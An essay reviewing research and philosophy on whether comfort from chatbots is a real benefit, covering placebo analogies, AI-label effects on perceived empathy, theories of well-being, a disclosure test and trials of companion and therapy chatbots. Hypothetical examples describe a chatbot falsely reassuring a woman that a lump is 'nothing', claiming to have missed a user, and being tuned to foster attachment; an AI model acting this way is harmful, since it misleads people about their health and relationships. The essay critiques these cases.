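Expectation may help people even when they aren't deceived. In an open-label placebo trial, researchers tell people that they are getting a placebo. Locher and colleagues ran such a trial on pain in 2017, asking whether the explanation people receive matters more than deception. People in an open-label trial might benefit from the explanation, the routine of taking something or the attention of the person who gives it to them, but not from mistakenly thinking that they have taken a drug. An honestly labeled chatbot reply is similar, since people know that no human wrote it but may still expect it to help.

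*Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* (Blease, 2025) describes experiments in which patients receive the same treatment either openly from a clinician or without their knowledge. The treatments work significantly better when patients know about them, so belief can add to the effect of a treatment that also works by other means.

### Expectations about the chatbot

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment on what people expect from a chatbot. Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes. They told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Regardless of what they were told, half of each group talked to the same chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other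 half talked to ELIZA.

Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with only 44% of those told it was malicious. People in the "caring" group rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly. The descriptions made more difference with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, perhaps because a flattering description has little effect when the chatbot can't match it.

The newspaper Dawn called this a version of the placebo effect. The comparison is loose because the main results are ratings of the chatbot, and people can rate a chatbot highly without feeling better.

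Beliefs also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively in turn. The opposite happened when people thought it was malicious, and both effects grew as the conversation went on. Because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, belief can work partly by changing what the chatbot says, whereas a sugar pill stays the same whatever the patient believes. Researchers can test the effect of belief more cleanly by keeping the reply the same and changing only what they say about its author.

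### Believing that a person wrote the reply

Most experiments of this kind have found that people value the same words less when they think AI wrote them. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations, each labeled as coming from a person or from AI. When the label named a person, they rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and they felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones.

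Reis and colleagues found a similar penalty for medical advice in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. People rated advice about 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when they thought it came from AI, and about 0.28 less reliable, but just as easy to understand. They rated advice no better when they thought a person and AI had produced it together than when they thought it came from AI alone.

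In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, people also felt less heard when they learned that AI had written the reply. The better wording of the AI replies offset this, so when every reply was labeled correctly, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

Festor and colleagues expected the same penalty but found limited evidence for it. In their first experiment, none of the label effects was significant. In the second, they reminded 500 readers of the supposed author on every page. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60, and ratings of how much the author seemed to share the friend's feelings from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on the other two measures.

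These results are closer to the earlier ones than the conclusions suggest. In the second experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations, almost the same as the penalty Reis and colleagues found for empathy. Even in the first experiment, readers rated GPT-4's advice 4.13 when they thought a person had written it and 3.91 when they thought AI had. The label's overall effect on quality had a p-value of 0.038, which is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Festor and colleagues had chosen. In their second experiment, though, the real author affected quality ratings about twice as much as the supposed author did.

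The experiments' design may also have weakened the effect of the label. In the first, 288 of 931 people could not correctly recall what the researchers had told them about the author. The researchers excluded them, but some of those who remained may also have paid little attention to the label. The researchers had also deliberately chosen the advice that sounded most human, and the readers had no breakup of their own to worry about. Festor and colleagues suggest that the effect may also have been weaker because people have become more used to AI.

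The type of reply probably matters too. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasized sharing the person's emotions and caring about them. This fits the penalty for shared feelings in Festor and colleagues' second experiment. "My heart aches for you" is harder to believe from a machine than from a person, while advice to wait a week before deciding is equally sound from either.

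An AI label can also make people feel better. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), 600 people imagined arriving late for work and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. Each person wrote about the incident, then heard the same supportive message and was told it came from either a coworker or AI. Those who thought it came from AI reported less anxiety (3.19 against 3.73 on a 5-point scale) and less stress (2.97 against 3.39). They also worried less about what the sender thought of them, which seemed to explain part of the difference. A second experiment, with 1,099 people, produced similar results even when the supposed human was a stranger from a support hotline.

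This advantage did not clearly extend to real exchanges. Raveendhran and Foulk had 448 people describe a bad encounter of their own and receive one reply, from a chatbot or another person. As before, those who wrote to the chatbot worried less about being judged, but they were not significantly less anxious, stressed or upset. Few people in either group had worried much about judgment, and the replies varied, which would make a small benefit hard to detect.

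In two later experiments, everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers told half of them it was a trained hotline worker. People who knew it was AI were more likely to say it had exceeded their expectations for empathy. People expect much less empathy from AI, so this doesn't mean they found it more empathic than the others did. In one of these experiments, those who knew it was AI also expressed more confidence that this form of support could help them feel better after bad encounters.

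When a reply is labeled as AI, people seem to conclude that nobody shares their feelings and that nobody is judging them. The widow might lose something if she wanted another person to grieve with her, while someone who felt humiliated by a supervisor might gain from knowing that no person would think less of them. In the invented example, the label could change a 10-point gain to 9 points for her and 11 for the employee. These opposite effects would explain much of the disagreement, but a proper test would have to compare grief and humiliation in the same experiment.

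Being assigned a human or AI may also feel different from choosing one. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* notes that participants in most of these studies could not choose which one replied, and *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) finds an advantage for AI only among people who chose it.

### How AI could strengthen placebo and nocebo effects

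Negative expectations can do harm, which researchers call the nocebo effect. For example, a patient may feel worse because they worry about a drug's side effects. Blease argues that generative AI could strengthen both placebo and nocebo effects, including through notes and messages that clinicians write with its help.

AI writes quickly, fluently and confidently, which patients may take as a sign of competence. It can explain medical terms that a hurried doctor would abbreviate, and its replies often express more concern than a doctor's notes do. Blease also suggests that AI could consistently phrase accurate information in a less frightening way. If 20% of patients get side effects from a drug, saying that 80% do not is equally accurate and may cause less worry.

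Chatbots could also create harmful expectations. A patient who notices or only fears an error in a chatbot's answer may become more anxious. Replies that seem too eager to please may make some people cynical. In a 2024 KFF survey that Blease cites, 56% of US adults already doubted the accuracy of health information from chatbots.

Blease acknowledges that direct evidence of placebo and nocebo effects in digital settings is still lacking. The 2023 experiment gives some evidence that people's expectations shape how they judge a chatbot. But fewer than half the people told the chatbot was malicious believed it, so negative expectations may be harder to create. The case for positive effects is stronger, because both Rubin and colleagues and Raveendhran and Foulk found that beliefs about the source changed how people felt.

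A confident tone can raise expectations whether or not the answer is correct. The woman with the lump might feel calmer if a chatbot fluently tells her "it's nothing" than if a hesitant friend says the same words.

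## Whether relief of this kind counts as a real benefit

People who say that comfort from a machine isn't real may mean that a widow who talked to a chatbot is no better off for it, that it is wrong to comfort someone this way, or that she needed something else, such as a person in the room. Someone can accept one of these complaints and reject the others.

Whether relief makes a person's life better is a separate question from whether it is permissible to produce it in a particular way, and from whether it is all the person needed. A nurse who tells a dying man that his estranged son is on the way, when nobody has reached the son, may improve the man's last afternoon and still wrong him. Someone who sits up all night with a friend who has found a lump does nothing wrong and makes the night easier, but the friend still needs an examination.

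### What makes a life better

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how good a life is for the person living it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, a grouping philosophers still commonly use.

Hedonists believe that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only suffering is bad in itself. On this view, the widow's relief is a benefit whatever caused it, and so is the calm of the woman with the lump, for as long as it lasts. But hedonists count feelings over a whole life, and one calm evening matters little compared with the suffering a late diagnosis could cause. If the lump is harmless and she never learns that the chatbot was guessing, a hedonist has no reason to think the reassurance made her life worse.

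Desire theorists believe that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The world must actually be as the person wants it, so feeling satisfied isn't enough. The chatbot gave the widow what she wanted if she wanted to feel less alone, but not if she wanted somebody to be with her.

Most of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed wanted honesty as well as comfort, and a false "it's nothing" would give them only the comfort. Some desire theorists count only the wants people would have if they knew the facts. The woman with the lump would hardly want a chatbot's verdict if she fully understood that it couldn't tell whether the lump was harmless.

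Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A typical list includes friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. A man might talk to a companion app every evening and believe that the chatbot misses him while he is at work. He would gain pleasure, but he would be mistaken about something important in his life and lack a friendship he thinks he has. These theorists rarely specify how much of one good makes up for the lack of another, so they could disagree about whether he is better off overall.

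L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), proposed that well-being is a person's own happiness with their life, provided that this happiness is informed and autonomous. He discusses a woman who is happy for years with a partner who is secretly unfaithful and using her. When she finds out, she may decide that those years were much worse than she had thought, or that she enjoyed them anyway. Sumner leaves that judgment to her. He also requires autonomy because manipulation or hardship can make people content with very little.

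The widow benefits on all of these theories, as long as she knows she is talking to a machine and wanted to feel less alone, so we can count her relief as a benefit without choosing between them. The choice of theory matters for the man with the companion app, because his relief depends on a mistake.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain while you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose your experiences in advance, perhaps two years' worth at a time, and once inside you wouldn't know you were there.

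Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is hardly any kind of person. They also want contact with a reality that humans didn't make. If these are good reasons, how a life feels from the inside can't be all that matters.

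Some critics doubt that the refusal shows what people value. Readers may be picturing the machine breaking down, or the family they would leave behind, although Nozick told them to ignore such problems. They may also prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. A little under half chose to stay when they knew only that their real life was quite different, and 87% chose to stay when De Brigard told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. The groups were small, but the answers suggest that attachment to a familiar life explains part of the refusal.

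Hedonists can also accept that people value reality and explain why. In *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), Matthew Silverstein argued that people come to want real achievements and real friends because pursuing them usually brings happiness. The desire then persists even in an imaginary case where satisfying it would make them less happy. A person can also prefer reality without being better off in it. A mother might refuse the experience machine for her children's sake, even if her own life would be less happy.

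None of these replies is decisive, but the widow's case doesn't depend on them. Nozick asks about giving up everything else for a life in the machine. The widow talks for twenty minutes and still has her friends and her work in the morning. Someone who would never enter the machine can happily spend an evening at the movies. The widow also knows that she is talking to an AI, and her alternative that night is a silent house, not the full life that Nozick's readers would be giving up. Even if experience isn't the only thing that matters, it can still matter a great deal.

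Nozick's experience machine is a closer match for the man with the companion. He doesn't know the truth about the evenings he spends with the app. If a mistaken belief about who loves him shapes how he spends ten years, Nozick's question about a whole life begins to apply.

### The dispute over empathic AI

Psychologists argue about similar questions when they discuss empathy. In Nautilus' *Your Chatbot “Friend” Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025), Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is taking another person's perspective, from motivational empathy, which is wanting to ease their pain, and affective empathy, which is sharing what they feel. Perry accepts that a chatbot can express an understanding of someone's situation and a wish to help, but she says it is faking when it claims to feel their pain.

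*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that chatbots' expressions of empathy could be a large benefit if they help more people feel heard and cared for. It leaves aside whether a chatbot can really feel for anyone. People tire of empathizing, tend to avoid it with strangers, and often favor their own group. ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies in the researchers' trials, but the trials were informal and used an early version.

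The four researchers don't think users have to be fooled. People can care about a television character they know to be fictional, and some evidence suggests that they can feel cared for by a chatbot in the same way. But the researchers call offering empathic AI without transparency "dishonest and manipulative", and say a technology should not depend on people's naivety to work.

Perry took a more skeptical view in a 2023 article, which Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) discuss in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* Perry wanted to explain why people like AI's sympathetic words until they learn that an AI wrote them. One explanation is that this knowledge destroys any sense that someone shares their pain. The other is that empathy takes a person time and effort, so offering it shows someone that they matter, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing when it offers sympathy.

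*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that human empathy carries information about the future, because people who receive real empathy from someone expect more closeness and commitment from that person later. If a neighbor sits with the widow until four in the morning, she learns that the neighbor would probably drive her to the hospital too. A chatbot's patience shows her only that the chatbot will be just as patient tomorrow.

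Tagesson and Stenseke, philosophers at Lund University, reject both of Perry's explanations. They argue that a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts it, so its value can't depend only on the recipient's attitude. Attitudes can also change, as they did when researchers told people that a chatbot cared about them. On whether empathy must be limited to seem genuine, they cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another social group. The people they hugged would hardly think the hug less genuine if they knew about that belief. Tagesson and Stenseke expect that a chatbot designed to put one person first would seem authentic to that person.

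The example of the parent helps Perry's case at least as much as it hurts it. The parent's empathy has value despite the child's doubts because the parent cares, so a chatbot that doesn't care can't supply that value just because its user comes to believe it does. Changing people's attitudes might make them feel better, but unless chatbots actually come to care, it would do so by spreading a false belief. The hug is also a poor comparison, since a person who thinks empathy is unlimited still has to walk over and give the hug.

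Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, distinguishes "thin" from "thick" empathy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* connects this distinction to effort. A friend who listens through a difficult conversation invests time and emotional energy and becomes vulnerable, while a chatbot can express concern without effort because it feels no concern. *A bridge, not a destination* (2026), an analysis of YouTube comments about AI and therapy, includes an example of what a machine might leave out. One commenter began to heal when their therapist reacted with horror to what they had gone through as a child. A chatbot could write that it was horrified, but the commenter valued having actually shocked someone.

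Crockett has also complained that contests between human and AI empathy are rigged. Jason D'Cruz, one of the four defenders of empathic AI, replied in a comment on Inzlicht's blog that written empathy is not second-rate, since love letters are no less human for being letters. D'Cruz objected instead that judges comparing two written replies are rating a performance and can't tell whether there is any feeling behind it. D'Cruz even guessed that most people won't feel heard once they know that nothing is hearing them.

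That guess looks too pessimistic. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, correctly labeled AI replies made people feel about as heard as human replies did. But someone can feel heard by one AI reply and still want a person. According to Nautilus, 40% of people in another experiment were willing to wait up to two years for a human response to an emotional experience rather than get a chatbot's response immediately. They wanted someone who could truly understand them, share their emotions and care. The other 60% preferred the immediate reply.

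The two camps now agree on much of the evidence. Inzlicht and Perry both co-wrote a 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*. It accepts that people rate AI's words highly, but lower when the words are labeled as AI's, and finds that people still prefer human empathy overall. The remaining dispute is largely about which question to ask. The defenders have a good case that the widow is better off after her conversation. The critics' best points concern whether she also needed something that a chatbot can't give.

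Whether relief counts as a real benefit depends on the kind of help. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) compares several medical uses. An AI that answers medical questions needs enough tact that patients keep asking and follow good advice, but it doesn't have to share their fear. Brusque answers can leave people too frightened or ashamed to seek more help. For long-term care or therapy, some researchers think patients benefit only if they sense that the caregiver has real feelings about what happens to them. Developers who want the same benefit from AI face a harder problem, because they must make patients feel cared for without misleading them.

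### Placebos and honesty

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton compares AI empathy to the wisdom of the crowd. When hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guess an animal's weight, their average can be closer than nearly all of the individual guesses. Thornton thinks a chatbot trained on the words of countless people comforting one another similarly averages out individual mistakes. This would explain how its replies can sound better than most people's without any feeling behind them.

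Thornton also compares AI empathy to placebos, and concludes that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. This claim is about whether using AI this way is permissible, so evidence that people feel better can't refute it. The asthma patients felt much better after using a placebo inhaler, but doctors still disagree about whether they may prescribe one.

The traditional objection to placebos is that the doctor has to deceive the patient. In *The Ethics of Giving Placebos* (1974), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that doctors who consider only the effect on the individual patient overlook wider harms. Patients who discover the deception may stop trusting honest doctors, and doctors who get used to small deceptions can move on to serious ones.

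Bennett Foddy defended the opposite view in *A Duty to Deceive* (2009). He argued that a deceptive placebo, used within proper limits, does not restrict patients' autonomy or breach their trust the way other medical lies do. He also argued that patients have reason to want doctors to be able to prescribe one. His argument is most convincing for a patient whom no other treatment would help, but least convincing when the false belief affects a decision, as it would for the woman with the lump.

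The American Medical Association's code of ethics takes a middle position on placebos. Doctors may use one if they explain that comparing different medications, including a placebo, can help them understand the patient's condition, and the patient gives general consent. They don't have to identify the placebo when they give it. The code also tells doctors not to use a placebo merely to placate a difficult patient, because that puts the doctor's convenience ahead of the patient's welfare. A similar objection would apply to a company that made its chatbot soothing mainly to keep customers.

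Thornton's comparison with placebos is imperfect because a consoling reply, unlike a sugar pill, can help through its content. The widow's case is also closer to an open-label placebo, since she knows she is talking to a machine. The comparison is strongest for a sentence like "I've been thinking about you all day", which comforts people only if they believe something false.

It also raises the worry that a placebo may replace a better treatment. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that people with access to high-quality human empathy would probably be less likely to turn to AI, and that AI should empower people instead of replacing them. This supports making human company easier to find, but it gives the widow no reason to put her phone down at three in the morning, when she has no one else to talk to.

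### A disclosure test

Sumner's requirement that happiness be informed and the defenders' demand for transparency both suggest a practical test. Relief passes if most of it would remain after the person learned what wrote the reply, whether anything felt the emotions it expressed, and what evidence supported its factual claims.

Relief that depends on a belief can still be a real benefit, because the belief may be true. An employee who has been humiliated at work may find a chatbot comforting because no colleague is listening. Telling them that they are talking to a machine doesn't lessen the relief, so it counts as a real benefit. But if they also wrongly assume that nobody at the company running the chatbot could ever read the conversation, the part of their relief that depends on secrecy doesn't count.

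The test's results are therefore a matter of degree. In the earlier invented example, an AI label reduced the gain from a supportive reply by only 1 point in 10. If a company passed off its chatbot as a person, customers would keep most of the relief after finding out, though they might be angry about the lie. The relief that remains is evidence about benefit, but it can't excuse a deception that the company could have avoided.

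The widow's relief passes this test easily. She knew from the start that a machine was answering, and her comfort came from putting the night into words and reading a kind, sensible reply. Learning how developers train chatbots would take away little of that comfort. Her relief would fail the test only if it depended on something she hadn't realized was false, such as a story the chatbot had invented about losing its own husband.

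The man with the companion app is harder to judge because people can half-believe something. Almost all the users in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) regarded AI empathy as a simulation. One said you can "fake yourself into believing" that the chatbot has empathy because this is a little more comforting. Someone who plays along like this resembles a reader absorbed in a novel, and the disclosure probably wouldn't bother them.

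But suppose the man literally believes the chatbot spent the day missing him. An ordinary chatbot does nothing between a user's messages, so it could not have missed him, even if chatbots are conscious. If he would feel foolish and bereft on learning this, the relief he got from that belief does not count as a real benefit. He may still have enjoyed the conversation itself, and that enjoyment can count.

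A developer could avoid the problem by not having the chatbot make such claims. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, goes further in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*. He wants AI systems never to say that they suffer, and to work consistently to dispel the illusion that they are sentient.

The relief of the woman with the lump fails completely, because it depended on her believing that the chatbot had evidence it didn't have. If she learned this, her fear would return at once, perhaps with anger at the time she had lost. Her relief fails even if the lump turns out to be harmless, because the chatbot was right only by luck. An honest reply that urged her to see a doctor might have brought less relief that evening, but nothing she learned later about the chatbot would have taken that relief away.

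### Where the test goes wrong

Learning where a comforting remark came from can spoil the comfort, even when the comfort harms nobody. Suppose a hospice nurse tells a widow, "You did everything you could for him." The nurse means it, and it is true. The widow might still be less moved if she learned that the nurse had picked up the sentence on a training course. Her comfort would then fail a test that requires comfort to survive disclosure of its source, although nobody had misled her about anything that mattered.

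Reminders can do the same. A chatbot that ended every message by saying it feels nothing would tell the widow only what she already knows and make the conversation worse. The constant reminders that Suleyman recommends could protect the man with the companion app while making the chatbot less helpful to her.

A better version of the test would be whether the person, when calm and fully informed, would object to having been comforted this way. The widow probably wouldn't object to the nurse's phrase or to a chatbot's warm tone. This is close to the American Medical Association's idea of general consent. A user could agree in advance that a chatbot will speak warmly without repeated disclaimers, just as a patient can agree to a placebo without knowing which pill it is. Ticking a box without reading the terms would not count as real agreement. Agreeing to a warm tone also would not mean agreeing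 to false statements about a lump.

Relief can also persist after disclosure when it shouldn't. A frightened woman may keep believing "it's nothing" even after someone explains that the chatbot couldn't know, because she wants it to be true. Long use of chatbots may change what people object to. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people who get used to tireless empathy from AI will come to think less of the limited, conditional empathy they get from other people. A man who had lost patience with his friends for this reason might sincerely say that he doesn't mind being comforted by a machine. Sumner's requirement of autonomy is a reason not to take his answer as final.

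The test also doesn't count harm to anyone else. *Go Cry to GPT* describes four studies of "empathy offloading." People who saw AI as more capable of empathy were less willing to empathize with others who were suffering. If the widow's sister calls less often because she assumes the chatbot is giving her enough support, the widow's relief could pass every version of the test even though the chatbot's existence leaves her with less company.

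Even relief that passes the test may not be all that someone needed. In Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), Perry points out that people sometimes need a friend to tell them to get out of bed, or that they did something wrong and should apologize. These remarks are unwelcome, so they bring little relief to measure. The widow's comfort at three in the morning can be honest and good for her, but she may still need someone to visit the next day.

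## How long the relief lasts

The widow's relief at three in the morning may be gone by breakfast. Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain in Belgium, distinguishes relief like hers from recovery, which means that recalling an upsetting event no longer upsets a person as much. People easily confuse the two because both feel like getting better.

### Sympathy and a new perspective

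People talk to someone about 80–95% of their emotional experiences, according to *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012). Most believe that talking gets the emotion out of their system, but experiments have not supported this. In *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?* (Zech and Rimé, 2005), some people talked about an upsetting experience, while others talked about something trivial or did another comparison task. The first group rated the session as more beneficial but had not recovered significantly more.

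Rimé argues that the thoughts behind an emotion keep it going. The event may have blocked a goal or contradicted the person's view of the world, or they may never have revised their first interpretation of it. Describing the event again doesn't change these thoughts and can revive the feeling. Sympathy eases the distress for some hours, but then both the distress and the wish to talk return. To recover, the person has to think about the event differently, which few people want to do while they are still upset.

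The woman whose manager harshly criticized her report in front of everyone may feel better tonight if the AI says "That sounds humiliating," but she will probably feel sick again when she sees the manager tomorrow. If the criticism concerned one chart and the manager treats everyone this way, a reply that helped her see this might make the memory bother her less from then on.

Nils and Rimé tested the theory on 89 pairs of friends or relatives. One person in each pair watched an upsetting film while the researchers told the other how to respond afterward. Some listeners were comforting and others stayed neutral, and within each group, some offered a positive way of looking at the film while others gave no opinion. Two days later, the viewers watched the film again. They had recovered only if their listener had offered a positive way of looking at it. Comfort made viewers feel better at the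 time, less lonely and closer to their listener, but on its own it did not make the second viewing easier.

Batenburg and Das found similar results with written replies. But a listener can offer both comfort and a new perspective, since one of Nils and Rimé's four groups received both.

The experiment is small, with only about 22 pairs in each group, and it is easier to reinterpret a film than a death. The pattern is also less clear in everyday life. When people track their emotions from day to day, episodes of anger, fear and sadness tend to end sooner if they share them, especially with someone comforting. But three days later, neither kind of sharing seems to affect how strongly they feel.

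If a widow lies awake thinking that she should have made her husband see a doctor sooner, a chatbot could help her examine that thought, and this might still help her the next night, even though no reply can bring him back.

### After one conversation

Two large trials by the UK government's AI Security Institute followed people for weeks after they first talked to a chatbot. In the first, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned about eight in nine to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss a hobby.

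About 95% of the participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. GPT-4o also gave advice to the hobby group, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it. People were reportedly slightly more likely to follow advice when GPT-4o had personal information about them (77.7%) than when it did not (73.6%). Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

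The researchers measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and sleep into a single score. One unit on this score is roughly one standard deviation. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These figures compare two groups, so they don't show whether anyone felt worse than before the conversation. Suppose that talking about a hobby raised the score by 0.15 and talking about a problem raised it by 0.06. Both groups would feel better than before, but the difference between them would be −0.09. Luettgau and colleagues write that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", but also that the conversations gave a temporary boost whichever topic people discussed. Both statements can be true only if the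 first means "reduced compared with the hobby group". By the follow-up, well-being in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level.

People who had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change things, or more inclined to tell researchers that something helped.

A single 20-minute chat would also have difficulty changing a score based on 90 questions about someone's life, so the score could easily miss an instrumental success. If a man followed GPT-4o's advice to see a physical therapist, his back might get much better while his overall well-being hardly changed. The trial is good evidence that one conversation about a problem doesn't make people generally happier weeks later than a chat about hobbies does, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the advice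 solved the problem.

### After four weeks of conversations

For the second trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults about AI companionship. In the main part, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

The researchers used a steering vector to vary how much the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user through humor, displays of emotion, talk about itself and signs of interest in the person. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a direction in those numbers can correspond to a trait. The researchers replaced the model's internal state, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the direction for relationship-seeking. They used five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). Unlike a written instruction, steering is hard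 for users to override, and researchers can adjust its strength much like the dose of a drug.

The table shows how people with a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above 0) differed from people with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0). Points are out of 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Mood right after a conversation | +2.53 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
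| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in the future | +5.83 points |

The initial lift in mood was small, and it shrank by about 0.12 points per session among people with a relationship-seeking chatbot. People gradually came to like the relationship-avoiding chatbots more. At the end of the month, the groups did not differ significantly in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection).

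Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics with a chatbot. After four weeks, those who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to a chatbot only once, so the daily emotional conversations probably did them no harm, though they may have missed a small benefit that the political conversations provided. The comparison with people who talked only once is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

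Kirk and colleagues also tracked how much each person liked the chatbot and how much they wanted it over time, measuring wanting by how sad the person felt when the week's conversations ended. For 45.2% of people, liking and wanting rose together, and for 18.1% both fell. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with addiction.

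That figure should be read with caution because it includes people whose chatbots were cold and formal. The researchers estimate that one more person would show the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the relationship-seeking chatbot was combined with emotional topics. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access, so some of what the researchers counted as growing attachment may have been ordinary sadness at saying goodbye.

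*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests that closeness can grow without any special warmth. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and some had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, at about the same rate in all three groups. They also found it more useful over time.

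Akbulut and colleagues did not measure lasting well-being, so their results don't show whether this closeness benefited anyone. The results also cover only the first few days. In the four-week trial, people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, so early closeness may not last. That trial and a 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT were both short compared with how long some people use these products.

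Both institute trials used models that are now well out of date. One used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the other used Llama-3.1-70B, which was much smaller than the leading models even at the time. Better models might give more useful replies, but nobody knows whether the relief would last longer. Who took part probably matters more. Both trials recruited from the general public and told participants when to talk and what to talk about. Many participants had little distress to relieve, unlike the widow, who picks up her phone because she can't sleep.

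### Trials of therapy chatbots

Trials with distressed people and chatbots built for therapy have had better results. In the Dartmouth trial, researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). Half used a chatbot called Therabot and half went on a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

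These percentages are changes from the start of the trial, so they don't show how much more Therabot's users improved than people on the waiting list. Dartmouth also quotes the senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, comparing the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, though nobody in the trial received that therapy.

The trial also doesn't show whether the relief would last if someone deleted the app. For four weeks, Therabot prompted people to talk about how they were feeling. The prompts then stopped, and the researchers measured symptoms again four weeks later. But people could still start conversations themselves during those last four weeks, so the final results show only that the improvement lasted while Therabot was available.

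A larger trial in Israel gives better evidence. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, to weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or to a waiting list. At the end, anxiety, scored from 0 to 21, had fallen about 2.2 points more with Kai than in either other group. Depression had fallen 2 points more with Kai than on the waiting list.

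A second paper from the same team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), appears to describe the same trial with slightly fewer students. It gives each group's average anxiety score:

| Group | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
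| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

Anxiety fell by 0.91 points among the students who used Kai and rose by 1.16 among those on the waiting list. More than half of the 2-point difference came from the students on the waiting list getting worse. In *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026), Anat Shoshani said that the trial took place during a long period of national stress, which probably affected the results. Kai may have protected students from that stress more than it relieved the anxiety they already had. Protection is valuable too, but saying that Kai "reduced anxiety by 2 points" would be misleading.

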